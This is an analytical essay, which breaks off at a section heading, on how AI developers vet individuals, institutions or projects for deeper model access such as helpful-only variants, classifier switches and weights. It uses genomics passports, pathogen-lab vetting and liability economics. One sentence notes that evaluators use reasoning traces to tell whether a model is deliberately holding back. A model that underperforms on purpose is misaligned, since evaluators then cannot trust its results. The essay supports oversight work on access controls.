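# Whether trust for research access to AI models should attach to individuals, institutions or projects

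## What is being trusted when a researcher gets deeper access

Most people use a powerful AI model through a public product, either a chat window or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to the model. Developers limit both by training the model to refuse certain requests and by running classifiers, separate programs that screen inputs and outputs. These limits prevent some misuse, but they also block some legitimate research. For example, researchers trying to measure how much a model could help an attacker will learn little if the model refuses to help. AI developers and governments therefore give some outside researchers deeper access, meaning any access beyond the public product. They have to decide whether to place their trust in a vetted person, an institution that answers for its staff, or a defined project, and this choice strongly influences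 which researchers get access and on what terms.

The practice is new, and *Structured Access* (Shevlane 2022) is an early account of it. The paper starts from the observation that an AI model is both information, which people can copy and share, and a tool, which they can use remotely without holding a copy. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can set "use controls" over who uses it, when and for what. Some of these controls are built into the software, and others are procedural. For example, a developer could keep a language model out of medical diagnosis by turning away users who want a diagnosis tool, without changing the training data. Schemes for researcher access are also procedural, but they loosen the software's limits for people who have passed a check.

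### Beyond the public product

The simplest kind of deeper access is reduced safeguards, which means the model refuses fewer risky but legitimate requests. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Anthropic released its Fable 5 model with a very broad biology classifier because it would otherwise have had to hold the model back for weeks or months. It later rewrote the classifier's rules to let more benign work through, but designed them so that the classifier would still generally trigger on dual-use biology, meaning research that could serve medicine or weapons. A virologist doing such research for an honest purpose is therefore likely to stay blocked, and has reason to ask for reduced safeguards. In computer security, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* serves professionals whose work the model interrupts, for example when they validate an exploit (code that takes advantage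 of a software flaw) or run an authorised test attack on a network. OpenAI runs a counterpart called Daybreak.

Researchers may want much more than fewer refusals. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) describe three increasing levels of access, based on three dimensions: access to the model, information about it, and time to work. They wrote for outside evaluators who test a model for dangerous capabilities, usually before release, but the levels fit other researchers well enough.

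Access Level 1 (AL1) is "black-box" access, since the evaluator sees what goes into the model and what comes out and nothing in between. The label undersells it. AL1 grants:

- an API to the model, with checkpoints, which are versions of the model from different points in its training;
- "helpful-only" variants, which have not had the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests;
- the raw chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model produces on the way to an answer;
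- a switch to turn the input and output classifiers on or off;
- basic information, such as the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), the dual-use topics in the training data, the company's assertions about its own test results, and a list of safety measures with figures on how well the filters perform;
- at least 20 business days.

Charnock and colleagues believe this is the minimum expected of companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In practice, access has fallen short of it, at least on time. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 Anthropic model, had about a week.

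Even at this level, the same access creates both the research value and the risk. With a helpful-only model, an evaluator can estimate the most the model could do for an attacker, but a malicious evaluator could get that same help from it. The reasoning text helps evaluators distinguish a model that cannot do a task from one that is holding back.

AL2 adds partial access to the model's workings. Evaluators can fine-tune the model (train it further on their own data), see the classifiers' responses, and read log-probabilities, the scores the model gives to possible next words. Evaluators can use these scores to get steadier results from fewer trials, but a skilled user can also infer details of the model's design from them, which the company regards as its property. Fine-tuning can bring out dangerous behaviour that ordinary prompting misses, and the method used to do so becomes a hazard if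 it leaks.

With AL3 the evaluator sees everything inside: the activations, which are the model's internal states as it processes a request, and the gradients, the signals by which it learns. AL3 also opens internal records, among them full reports and transcripts of the company's own tests, the thresholds at which filters trigger, and the collections of hostile prompts used in safety training. This should allow the most accurate assessment of risk. It also carries the most danger of theft or reconstruction of the model. The case for its value rests so far on experiments with openly available models, because in January 2026, by the account of Charnock and colleagues, no outside evaluator had yet piloted such access on a closed one. (In November 2026 OpenAI announced another arrangement, under which, as NPR reported in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be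 enough* (2026), staff of four outside organisations become "embedded assessors".)

The ladder combines two kinds of depth that call for different kinds of trust: how much the model will do for the researcher, and how much leaves the developer's hands. Shevlane's distinction between tool and information applies here, because a developer can switch off a helpful-only API at any time but cannot take back a transcript, a list of filter thresholds or a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, builds this difference into its rules. It sorts AI tools trained on biological data into four levels of risk and demands more of the user at each higher level. For tools above the lowest level, a user who works through a monitored API faces the checks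 required for a full copy of a tool one level down. A developer that grants access to a reduced-safeguards API is therefore trusting conduct it can watch and cut short, while one that hands over records or weights has to trust the recipient permanently.

### Three units of trust

Four questions tell the units apart.

| | Individual | Institution | Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who applies? | The researcher | A signing official, who can bind the institution | One researcher or a team, with a written plan |
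| What does the developer check? | Identity, public record, security of the account | Legal existence, authority to sign, internal controls | The question, methods, materials and people, and the need for access |
| What does the approval cover? | That person's work within the programme's rules | The staff whom the institution admits, for the agreed purposes | The stated study and nothing else |
| When does it end? | At a renewal date, or when the developer withdraws it | When the agreement lapses or the developer terminates it | On the study's end date |

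At the entry level of the cyber schemes, approval is almost purely individual. Someone applying alone to Anthropic shows government photo ID, may have to take a live selfie, describes the security work and accepts the terms. The approval covers only that person. OpenAI asks individual applicants to be adults on a paid plan and to protect their account with a physical security key.

Trust attaches to an institution when someone with authority signs for it and it takes on duties. Under the terms in OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, the applicant must have the authority to apply on the organisation's behalf, and the research must fit the organisation's mission. The terms also cover internal matters that no individual could vouch for: channels for reporting misconduct, controls against malicious insiders, and a named person who oversees use of the programme. The organisation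 must report suspected misuse within 24 hours.

Trusting an institution involves much more than checking a researcher's affiliation, though the two are easy to confuse. Carter and Butchello would let a user take a full copy of a low-risk tool after little more than a check of their institutional email address. The address is a fact about the person, but the university has signed nothing, may not know of the request, and owes the developer nothing if the user misuses the tool.

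Project approval is the narrowest of the three. Carter and Butchello reserve it for full copies of the riskiest tools. The user must have a specific project that needs the tool, and the checker may read the grant documents, look for institutional support or oversight, and call a colleague who knows the plans. In AI schemes of late 2026, the project more often serves as a limit within another kind of approval. OpenAI's biology terms limit an approved organisation to the uses described in its application. Anthropic requires an approved security firm to get further approval for each service or product it provides to customers.

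These cases suggest that working schemes combine trust in individuals, institutions and projects. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* describes a plan under which the company verifies a principal investigator, the scientist who leads a laboratory, at an academic or nonprofit institution, then relies on that investigator to add and vouch for the lab's other members. Other designs change the unit of trust with the depth of access. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes anonymous use at the lowest tier, registered identity in the middle, and vetted organisations and purposes at the top.

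Schemes are worst at answering the fourth question, when the approval ends. Lavinda (2026), in *After the Award*, coded the public terms of ten programmes that give academics access to advanced AI, as they stood on 19 September 2026. Six stated no duration. The other four set a year, though Anthropic's verification programme for the life sciences set about half a year for high-risk work. Most of the ten provide credits or seats on ordinary models, so the finding may be weak evidence about schemes that guard something more dangerous. Still, an approval with no end date is in effect a standing judgment about a person or an institution, whatever project the applicant described.

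### Identity, competence and intent

A check on an applicant can cover identity, competence or intent. Identity is whether applicants are who they claim to be. Competence is whether they can do the work and whether they can look after what they receive. These are separate skills and need separate evidence, such as a certificate in offensive security for the first and an outside audit of an organisation's security controls for the second. Intent is what applicants mean to do with the access.

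A developer that vets individuals can verify their identity about as reliably as a bank can, and can judge their research competence from publications, credited vulnerability reports and talks. It can check the security of a person's account, but can tell much less about how carefully someone working alone stores sensitive material. It can only infer intent from past conduct.

When a developer trusts an institution, it identifies a legal entity and relies on the institution to know its own people. Institutions document good custody best. For its second cyber tier, for example, Anthropic wants applicants to attest to controls such as background checks and organisation-managed devices. The developer does not learn how skilled the individual user is unless it asks separately, as Anthropic does when it requires in-house attack-testing teams to show certifications, published work or a redacted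 test report. As for intent, a supervisor may notice a change in a colleague that no developer could see from outside, but the developer learns of it only if the institution passes it on.

A project application contains the fullest statement of intent, which the developer can compare with the record of actual use. A sensible method is also some evidence of competence. But a dishonest applicant can write a good plan, and the plan does not prove who wrote it, so project approval needs a separate identity check.

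Vetting an individual, an institution or a project does not directly reveal intent. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI listed "clearer signals of intent", stronger verification and better visibility into use as supports for granular controls on riskier capabilities. OpenAI acknowledges on its application page, *Request Daybreak Access*, that identification and use-case information will not prevent all misuse. Anthropic prohibits any request with stated malicious intent, but this rule only catches attackers who state their intent. The cyber schemes therefore continue monitoring after approval. Anthropic requires most participants to let it retain their data, and it may narrow or withdraw access if it sees activity that violates its policies.

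### Three applicants

Suppose three applicants ask a developer for the same model with reduced safeguards so they can study how much it could help someone attack software. All three are honest, but the developer does not know that.

The independent researcher has published vulnerability findings for ten years but has no institution that can or will sponsor the work. The doctoral student is in the second year at a large university and has a supervisor, a university legal office and almost no publications. The evaluation nonprofit has eight staff and no security certificate, and its four-month study has a written protocol and named researchers.

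| | Individual as unit | Institution as unit | Project as unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent researcher | Strong: the public record is the evidence | Cannot apply: nobody can sign | Can apply with a plan, but open-ended exploration fits badly |
| Doctoral student | Passes on identity, weak on record | Gets in if the university signs and admits the student | Can apply with a thesis study, probably leaning on the supervisor |
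| Evaluation nonprofit | Staff apply one by one, and some may fail | Can sign, but may lack the controls | Strong: the study is already defined, though access stops after month four |

The same honest request for deeper access succeeds or fails depending on whether the developer assesses the researcher, the institution or the project, because each of these favours a different applicant.

The units also differ on promotion, accountability and exclusion. Promotion is the move from one tier of access to a deeper one. If the independent researcher does well with reduced safeguards and next needs log-probabilities or internal records, there has to be some basis for granting the move, and Anthropic and OpenAI now reserve their deeper cyber tiers for organisations. Accountability is about who bears the penalty for a breach. When the doctoral student leaves a transcript on a shared drive, the penalty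 could fall on the student, the supervisor, the whole university or the study. Exclusion means shutting people out before anyone has looked at their work, as the second column shows for the independent researcher.

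## The case for vetting individual researchers

Vetting individuals is the only approach that gives lasting access to people without an employer. The independent researcher in the last example could qualify for access on their public track record alone and keep it after any one study ended.

A simpler argument is that individuals commit the breaches. Even when a university signs the access agreement, a single researcher types the harmful request or copies a transcript to a personal laptop, and the university's reputation does little to predict which of its thousands of staff will do so. People also change jobs. Someone who handled a sensitive model carefully for three years is presumably just as careful at a new employer, and someone who lost access for misconduct is no safer after moving. If the record attaches to the person, the next developer they apply to can use it in both cases.

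### OpenAI's reasons for checking identity

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), the February announcement of its pilot, notes that someone who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in "my code" may want to patch the code or attack it. A filter that checks only the request cannot distinguish the two, so it has to allow both or block both. OpenAI argued that such restrictions had long hindered good-faith security work, and it proposed considering who was asking as well as what they asked.

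In April OpenAI widened the programme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. It gave the further reason that risk depends on the user and the level of access as well as on the model. It also wanted objective criteria that it could apply automatically, because it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at the company, told reporters that no one should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*. Anthropic, by contrast, was then giving about 40 organisations access to Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at exploiting software flaws for wide release.

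The argument from ambiguity is weaker than it seems, because an identity check does not reveal intent. OpenAI has individuals submit a photo of a government ID, which the identity-checking firm Persona processes, but a dishonest person can hold a valid ID. The check does give the developer someone it can ban or report, though that person could rarely pay for a large harm.

A better argument is scale. A company can run automated identity checks on thousands of strangers, but if it picks partners by hand, it will tend to pick those it has heard of. Even so, OpenAI did not rely on identity alone for GPT-5.4-Cyber, its most permissive model at the time, which it released first to a limited group of vetted vendors, organisations and researchers.

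### Registered access in genomics

Researchers who share human DNA and health data have worked on the same problem for longer. They traditionally chose between open access, where anyone can download the data, and controlled access, where a committee usually reviews each applicant's research plan for each project. In *Registered access* (2018), Dyke, Linden and colleagues proposed a tier between the two on behalf of the Global Alliance for Genomics and Health (GA4GH), an international coalition that promotes data sharing. Users would qualify by their role, as a "bona fide researcher" or a clinical care professional, and could then use all the data in the tier without describing a project.

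The process has three steps:

1. **Authentication.** Applicants prove who they are and give their position, affiliation and institutional contact details. They also need evidence of their role. A researcher's home institution can confirm it, or a colleague whose own institution has already done so can vouch for the newcomer. Clinicians may give a licence number instead.
2. **Attestation.** Applicants agree to a standard set of seven statements. Among other things, they promise to respect the limits of the patients' consent, to keep the data secure and not to try to identify anyone in it.
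3. **Authorisation.** A registry passes the user's status to the service that holds the data, and the service decides whether to open it. The registry and the service can be in different countries, so the service has to trust the registry's checks.

Dyke and colleagues considered using publications as evidence of a researcher's status. They had doubts, partly because a publication list may reveal little about what someone does now and partly because predatory journals will publish poor work. They intended vouching mainly for students and trainees, who may have neither a post nor a publication. All registered users would see who had vouched for whom, and anyone who vouched carelessly might be liable. They based it on the practice of Debian, a community of volunteers who maintain an operating system. Debian admits a newcomer's cryptographic key only after an existing member has signed it, under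 strict rules that include meeting in person and showing photo ID.

The doctoral student from the earlier example would do well under these rules because the supervisor could vouch. The independent researcher, who has no home institution, would have more difficulty and would need either a confirmed colleague willing to take the risk of vouching or a case-by-case decision from a data access committee, the kind of body that rules on controlled data. Registered access attaches to a person, but most of its evidence comes from employers. Dyke and colleagues found that deciding which organisations to trust was often more controversial and difficult than verifying an individual's identity and role.

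Some schemes depend less on employers. The Critical Assessment of Genome Interpretation, which has run since 2010, sorts its datasets into tiers by sensitivity and registers users ranging from unaffiliated researchers to well-known scientists. A mentor can vouch for a student who needs access to a more sensitive tier.

### A passport with visas

Registered access was at the pilot stage in 2018, and the technical standard that grew out of this work has gone further. *GA4GH Passport standard for digital identity and access permissions* (Voisin, Linden and colleagues, 2021) describes a digital identity that carries five types of signed statements about its holder, called visas.

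| Visa | What it records | Who or what stands behind it |
|---|---|---|
| ResearcherStatus | The holder is a bona fide researcher or clinician | Usually the home organisation |
| AffiliationAndRole | The holder's post at a named institution | Usually the home organisation |
| AcceptedTermsAndPolicies | The holder has accepted certain terms | The holder's own agreement |
| ControlledAccessGrants | The holder may use a particular restricted dataset | The data access committee |
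| LinkedIdentities | Two accounts belong to the same person | Proof that the holder controls both |

When a researcher signs in, a broker collects the visas from the bodies that issue them and passes them to the computing service that holds the data. The service checks their digital signatures and compares them with its own rules. If a visa is missing or the service cannot verify it, the researcher does not get in.

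This separation is useful for AI access because it lets a developer use different issuers and expiry dates for a fact about a person and a permission to use one resource. But the Passport only partly supports the claim that a record can follow someone between jobs. Voisin and colleagues describe a typical agreement under which a researcher loses a dataset grant on leaving the institution that co-signed for it. A service can enforce this by requiring both the grant and a current affiliation visa, so a researcher who moves keeps their identity but loses the permission.

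Passports convey a researcher's breaches even less well than their approvals. None of the five visas records a breach. An issuer can revoke a visa, but the next data holder then sees only that it is missing, as it would be for someone who never applied. For approvals, GA4GH explains in its technical guidance that a passport conveys the grant of access but not the conditions or the details of the approval process. An AI developer reading one would learn that a committee had approved access, but not how thoroughly it had reviewed the request.

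Passports have been adopted, but unevenly. GA4GH approved the standard in October 2019. Two years later, Voisin and colleagues counted three groups of users: ELIXIR (Europe's shared infrastructure for life-science data), the US National Institutes of Health, and the charity Autism Speaks. Thirty-two ELIXIR services could read Passports, though some were still in testing, and the European Genome-Phenome Archive could deliver visas on behalf of 1,349 data access committees. Those committees review proposed research, so much of what Passports carry is project approval attached to a person's identity. A later paper, *FAIR data retrieval for sensitive clinical research data in Galaxy*, reports that a tool for fetching the archive's data into Galaxy, a popular analysis platform, did not yet support Passports.

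A service can use the standard to verify that a visa is genuine, but not to determine which issuers deserve trust. Voisin and colleagues acknowledge that this would take further requirements and someone to assess and certify the issuers.

### The Researcher Passport in social data

A similar idea appeared in the social sciences at about the same time. ICPSR, a data archive at the University of Michigan, holds survey and other social data, some of it confidential. Its director, Margaret Levenstein, led a 2018 report that proposed a "Researcher Passport". The University of Michigan Institute for Social Research's *Report details progress on new researcher credentialing system* (2018) presented the passport as a response to the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a British firm improperly obtained the data of 87 million Facebook users. Tyler (2018), in *Researcher Credentialing for Administrative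 Data*, a talk on the same research, blamed a more routine problem, slow and redundant identity checks, for holding back the reuse of restricted data.

Tyler, Bleckman and Levenstein (2018) proposed that a central authority verify a researcher's identity and issue a passport with a tier showing which levels of secure data the holder could request through a shorter process. The custodian of each dataset would still decide whether to issue a visa for it. The central authority would grade each researcher once for all custodians, whereas the GA4GH Passport gives each service separate facts about the researcher to assess for itself. A shared grade saves more work, but a mistake in it would affect every custodian that relies on it.

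ICPSR planned to pilot its Researcher Passport in the autumn of 2018. Five years later, a presentation titled *Researcher Passport* (2023) still listed sharing verified credentials with reviewers as a future step. According to ICPSR's *From Plan to Reality* (2024), the passport became the archive's login system in early 2024, but users of restricted data, for whom it was designed, stayed on the old system for the time being.

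The Researcher Passport name has since spread widely. Everyone who uses ICPSR's data needs a Researcher Passport account, and ResearchDataGov, a portal for requesting restricted US government data, has adopted it too, according to the Learn & Work Ecosystem Library's *ResearchDataGov (RDG)*. But according to ICPSR's *What is Researcher Passport?*, users can log in with a LinkedIn, Google or ORCID account. A Google login shows that someone controls an email address, not that they are a careful researcher. There is also little public evidence that data custodians now rely on one another's vetting as Levenstein's team hoped.

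A central record of researchers also creates a risk for them. Schaub and Thomer used the Researcher Passport as the test case for a privacy impact assessment, a structured review of how a system could harm the people whose data it holds. A file of someone's identity, employers and access history would be worth stealing, and if it also recorded breaches, there would need to be a way to correct mistakes.

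### What a check can catch

The case for vetting individuals assumes that vetting can tell a dangerous applicant from a safe one. Suppose that 10,000 people apply for a model with reduced safeguards and 10 of them are malicious. The check stops 60% of the malicious applicants and wrongly refuses 2% of the honest ones. These numbers are invented, but they are reasonably favorable to the check.

| | Malicious | Honest |
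|---|---|---|
| Refused | 6 | about 200 |
| Admitted | 4 | about 9,790 |

The check reduces the share of malicious users from one in 1,000 applicants to about one in 2,450 admitted users. But it turns away about 33 honest people for every attacker it stops, so only 3% of the people it refuses are malicious. Honest applicants outnumber malicious ones so heavily that even a small error rate among them produces most of the refusals. For half of the refusals to be correct, the check could wrongly refuse no more than about 0.06% of honest applicants, or six of the 9,990. Making it stricter may not help much. A check that stopped nine of the ten attackers but refused 10% of honest applicants would turn away 999 honest people.

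A developer should therefore never treat a refusal as proof that the applicant meant harm, and should offer a second review to anyone it refuses. Mistakenly approving four attackers may be tolerable if they only get access to a monitored API, but approving even one may be unacceptable if researchers receive a copy of the weights.

Vetting individuals can make a refusal last, because reliable identity checks stop a rejected applicant from coming back under a new name. Without those checks, a malicious applicant who faced an independent 60% chance of being stopped at each attempt would have a 78% chance of getting in within three attempts.

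The vetting of people who work with dangerous germs may be the best comparison for which figures exist. In the United States, nobody may work with "select agents", such as the bacteria that cause anthrax, without a security risk assessment by the FBI. The Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates this work, had 8,902 approved individuals at the end of 2024. During that year it granted 4,210 approvals, counting renewals and people approved at more than one site, and barred 18 people, or roughly 0.4% of decisions. In each year from 2015 to 2023, it barred between 10 and 30 people. Four people appealed in 2024 and none succeeded.

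The refusal rate is far below the 2% in the invented example because the assessment only checks electronic records against a list of legal restrictions. Of the 18 people refused, seven were in the country unlawfully, six had serious criminal convictions, three were unlawful drug users, one was under indictment and one had a formal finding of mental incapacity. The check involves almost no judgement, so it probably produces few factual errors but can hardly detect a person with a clean record and bad intentions.

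The figures also don't show how many dangerous people the check missed, because nobody knows how many applied, and some may never have tried. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Security Risk Assessments*, a laboratory's responsible official has to submit each person's details, so applicants have usually gone through an employer before the FBI checks them. The programme reports no illness among the general public from work in regulated laboratories since it began in 2003. But inspectors made 196 visits in 2024 alone and the laboratories must follow strict containment rules, so the personnel check can explain only part of this good record.

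### When a vetted person changes

The most serious objection is that a check describes someone only as they were on the day it was done. A trustworthy researcher may later become ill, angry or short of money, or face threats against a relative, and these changes might not show up in a criminal record.

The usual example of an insider threat is Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had worked at a US Army laboratory since 1980. In 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax spores, killing five people and making 17 others ill. In February 2010 the Justice Department and the FBI closed their investigation and concluded that Ivins had planned and carried out the attacks alone. If they were right, the attacker was an insider with legitimate access.

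No court tested the evidence against Ivins, so his guilt remains unproven. He denied involvement and killed himself in 2008 as prosecutors prepared to indict him, and his family and some friends continued to say he was innocent, as the San Mateo Daily Journal reported. The FBI had asked the National Research Council to review its science, and in 2011 the council's committee, which took no view on anyone's guilt, found that the scientific evidence alone could not settle where the spores came from. The genetic results were consistent with the spores coming from a flask at Ivins's laboratory but did not prove it, and the link was weaker than the Justice Department had stated.

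Even on the FBI's account, it is not clear that Ivins changed. A panel of psychiatrists and other experts later studied his medical records under a court order. Its chairman, Gregory Saathoff, said that Ivins's history of mental illness in 1980 would have disqualified him from a security clearance had anyone known of it, according to Good Morning America. If so, the first check failed too. The Arizona Daily Star pointed out that Saathoff was a longtime FBI consultant, so the panel's view calls for some caution. A deeper first check would still have limits, because no member of the panel believed a "bioterrorist profile" exists, according to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Amerithrax* (2012).

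Whether or not Ivins sent the anthrax letters, the system of continuing review after 2001 was weak. The Army gave him a security clearance in September 2004, three years after the letters, and did not have to reinvestigate its laboratory workers periodically until 2009, CBS News reported. It withdrew his access to the anthrax strain used in the attacks only in November 2007, after the FBI had searched his house.

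Defenders of individual vetting reply that the check should be repeated. US select-agent assessments were valid for five years in 2004, according to the CDC, which helps run the programme, and are now valid for three. With about 8,900 approved people, a three-year cycle means nearly 3,000 renewals a year, and an annual cycle would triple that. Under the three-year cycle, someone who changes the week after a check is not due for another for almost three years.

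Repeating a check also repeats its errors. If the developer in the invented example ran a fresh check, with the same error rates, on everyone it admitted, it might catch two or three of the remaining four attackers. But it would also cut off another 196 honest researchers, some of them in the middle of a study. Even this estimate is optimistic, because it assumes the second check draws on new information. Running the same search on the same records will mostly pass the same people.

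Suitability monitoring is meant to supply the new information. Between checks, supervisors and colleagues watch for and report signs of distress or odd behaviour, and some jobs also include a medical review. This could catch changes that databases would miss. It also takes staff time, intrudes on private life, and may lead people to hide an illness they would otherwise have treated. Suspicion can also fall on the wrong person. Before the FBI settled on Ivins, it spent years trying to build a case against Steven Hatfill, who had once worked at the same laboratory, and then dropped it.

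Unlike a germ laboratory, an AI developer can watch the work itself. If a researcher who has spent months testing one kind of software suddenly starts asking about power stations, the logs will show it, whether the cause is a change of motive, a threat or a stolen password. This works only if the developer can see how its models are used. OpenAI warned in April that its more permissive models may come with limits on "no-visibility" arrangements, under which it keeps no record of requests. Logs also don't track what happens to a transcript after someone downloads it, and they cannot show that a person has stopped sleeping or started to talk about revenge. Somebody nearby has to notice those signs, and an independent researcher may work alone.

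## The case for relying on institutions that answer for their staff

A researcher with an employer usually has colleagues who might notice a grudge, lack of sleep or a transcript saved on an unapproved laptop. A university or company has checked references and sees its staff regularly, so it can act on small problems long before a developer hears of them. It can issue encrypted laptops and take them back when someone leaves, and it can warn, suspend or dismiss people. If these measures fail, it has money to pay damages if a court orders them, and the developer can refuse it access to future models, which it will probably want.

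The part about money is the most developed, because economists studied it in the 1980s for accidents in general.

### Who could pay for a breach

In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) analysed people and firms that cannot pay in full for the harm they might cause. Someone who owns $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000, because they cannot lose more than they have. The threat of a lawsuit therefore deters them too little, so they take up risky activities they would avoid if they bore the full cost, and they take too little care while doing them.

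Suppose a researcher with $200,000 in assets could sell a developer's confidential test records for $50,000, and the sale would cause $10 million of harm. If there is a 20% chance that the leak is traced to the researcher, the expected penalty is 20% of $200,000, or $40,000. That is less than the gain, so liability would not deter a researcher who cared only about money. An institution that had to pay for the breach, and could pay in full, would expect to lose 20% of $10 million, or $2 million. It would get none of the $50,000, so it has good reason to spend on prevention.

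Liability fails to deter the researcher in this example for two separate reasons. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan's *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers* distinguishes a cap on what the injurer can pay from a proportional cut in liability, such as one caused by a low chance of detection. Removing either would deter this researcher, who would lose $200,000 if detection were certain and would expect to lose $2 million if they were rich enough to pay in full. Raising the chance of detection from 20% to just over 25% would also be enough. An institution might therefore deter more by noticing what its staff do than by being rich, although the numbers are invented and the 25% threshold depends on them.

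Shavell's analysis is mainly about carelessness, which is probably a more common problem than theft. Let *x* be the cost of taking care, *p(x)* the chance of an accident, which falls as care rises, and *L* the harm. The best level of care for society minimises *x + p(x)L*. A person who is liable for any harm they cause, but whose assets *y* are less than *L*, will roughly minimise *x + p(x)y* instead, and so take less care.

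For example, suppose that secure storage costs $5,000 and cuts the chance of an accidental leak from 2% to 1%. If a leak would cause $10 million of harm, the storage prevents $100,000 of expected harm. With a 20% chance of detection, it saves the institution $20,000 in expected payments, but saves a researcher who can pay at most $200,000 only $400, so only the institution would buy it. Shavell found that the problem is milder under a negligence rule, where anyone who took proper care is not liable. But even then, the researcher would spend $5,000 to avoid an expected payment of $800.

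One of Shavell's remedies is vicarious liability, which makes one party pay for another's wrongs, as employers often must for their employees. He expects it to reduce risk to the extent that the party made liable has assets to lose and can control the person who might cause harm. Many institutions have few assets and little control over their staff. The eight-person evaluation nonprofit described earlier might own less than a senior researcher, and someone working alone could register a company without gaining any money or colleagues.

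A developer could require a minimum level of assets, but Shavell objects that such rules are undiscriminating. In his example, an accident at a chemical plant could cost several million dollars but is so unlikely that the expected loss is only about $100,000. A law requiring every operator to own $2 million would shut out some who would willingly pay the $100,000 and might take fairly good care. A rule that only institutions may apply similarly turns away careful independent researchers along with careless ones.

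### Whether an institution can control its staff

The threat of a lawsuit against an institution improves safety only if it changes what the staff do. Sykes, in *The Economics of Vicarious Liability* (1984), argued that whether it does depends largely on how well an employer can observe its employees. An employer that can observe them easily can order precautions, check that people take them and dismiss anyone who does not. The penalties can be modest because employees know that the employer will catch violations.

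If the employer cannot observe precautions, it can only reward or punish people according to whether harm occurs. A further fine would not deter an employee whom the first judgment would bankrupt. Sykes allowed that vicarious liability could make employees less careful, because employers might cut pay to cover the expected judgments and leave employees with less to lose, but he thought this effect was probably minimal. He also pointed out that an employer can punish a small breach severely, whereas a court cannot award more than the harm done. A laboratory could dismiss someone for sharing a password even if it caused no harm.

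If dismissal would cost the researcher another $100,000 in future earnings, the expected penalty in the earlier calculation, at a 20% chance of detection, rises from $40,000 to $60,000, which is more than the gain. If the institution's own checks also doubled the chance of detection to 40%, the expected penalty would be $120,000. Most of this deterrent comes from the risk of losing the job and from supervision. Sykes cited evidence, already decades old when he wrote, that employers very rarely make employees reimburse them for a court judgment.

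Institutions probably differ a lot in how closely they can monitor their staff. A company that manages its staff's devices can detect a large download, whereas a professor may run a laboratory for years with little scrutiny from the university. Since the developer can monitor requests through its API, the institution's advantage is in monitoring what happens elsewhere, for example to downloaded transcripts or copied weights. This suggests that relying on an institution is most valuable at the deepest levels of access, where the developer can monitor least.

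### A shared reputation

An institution can also lose its good reputation with developers. Tirole (1993), in *A Theory of Collective Reputations*, compared this to buying a car. The buyer does not know who built the car, so judges it by the brand, which gives the manufacturer an interest in dismissing workers who do bad work. Tirole called this "delegated exclusion". Similarly, a developer that knows little about individual researchers can judge a university by its record, so the university has a reason to find and remove careless people before they spoil access for everyone.

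Tirole modeled a related case mathematically. An outsider assigns each member of a group either a valuable task, which a cheat could ruin, or a less valuable one, where cheating does less damage. Deeper access fits the first description well, and the public product fits the second. The outsider knows only part of each person's past, so they also consider how the group generally behaves. In an honest group, a clean personal record earns trust, so members have reason to protect it. In a group with a bad reputation, people gain little from being honest, so fewer of them are honest and the group deserves its reputation.

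Tirole found that a single burst of cheating could leave a group dishonest permanently. People with tarnished records have less reason to reform, and outsiders cannot tell newcomers from them, so the newcomers inherit the suspicion. If it lasts long enough, they also find that honesty is not worthwhile. *The Dynamics of Collective Reputation* (Levin, 2009) added random changes in conditions to the model. A group with a strong reputation could keep it even after conditions worsened, while a group with a poor one might not benefit when they improved.

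If AI access works similarly, a famous university could keep its access long after its controls had weakened, while a little-known college with excellent controls could wait years to get it. Neither Tirole nor Levin was writing about research access. Developers can reduce the problem by inspecting an institution's controls directly. Institutions also have a stronger incentive to maintain their controls if a developer suspends the whole institution for one member's breach, though innocent colleagues then lose access too.

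### Where liability gives out

The $2 million figure is based on the assumptions that the institution could pay in full and that the law would force it to. The table changes those assumptions but keeps the 20% chance of detection.

| Who pays | Harm | Most they can lose | Expected payment | Share of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher who owns $200,000 | $10 million | $200,000 | $40,000 | 0.4% |
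| Institution able to pay in full | $10 million | $10 million | $2 million | 20% |
| Institution whose contract caps liability at $1 million | $10 million | $1 million | $200,000 | 2% |
| Public university immune from the claim | $10 million | Nothing | Nothing | 0% |
| Institution with $1 billion, after a catastrophe | $100 billion | $1 billion | $200 million | 0.2% |

Even in the best case, the institution expects to pay for only a fifth of the harm, because four out of five breaches go undetected. A cap in the contract cuts that share by a further nine-tenths.

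Immunity matters because many US public universities count as part of a state government, and state law often restricts both lawsuits against them and their power to promise compensation. OpenAI's biology terms require customers to cover the company's costs if a third party makes a claim over use that broke the terms, but exempt government entities that the law forbids to agree to this. A private university and a public one could therefore commit the same breach and owe OpenAI different amounts. The promise protects OpenAI and does not directly compensate anyone who was hurt.

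The last row matters most for AI models that could help someone start a pandemic. Such a breach would be very unlikely, which weakens the incentive created by an expected payment of $200 million. If the chance in a given year were one in 10,000, the institution would have reason to spend only up to $20,000 a year to prevent it, while the expected harm to everyone would be $10 million a year. Insurance does not necessarily close this gap. Shavell showed that full cover can make customers less careful if insurers cannot observe how careful they are.

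Shavell suggested safety regulation and criminal penalties as further remedies. A developer that requires background checks and secure devices before granting access is using a private form of safety regulation, which works even if the institution could not pay for a disaster. Its value depends on whether the developer chose the right requirements. Prison can deter an individual who has no money, but it punishes the researcher and does not change the institution's incentives.

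### Signing officials, library cards and authorised institutions

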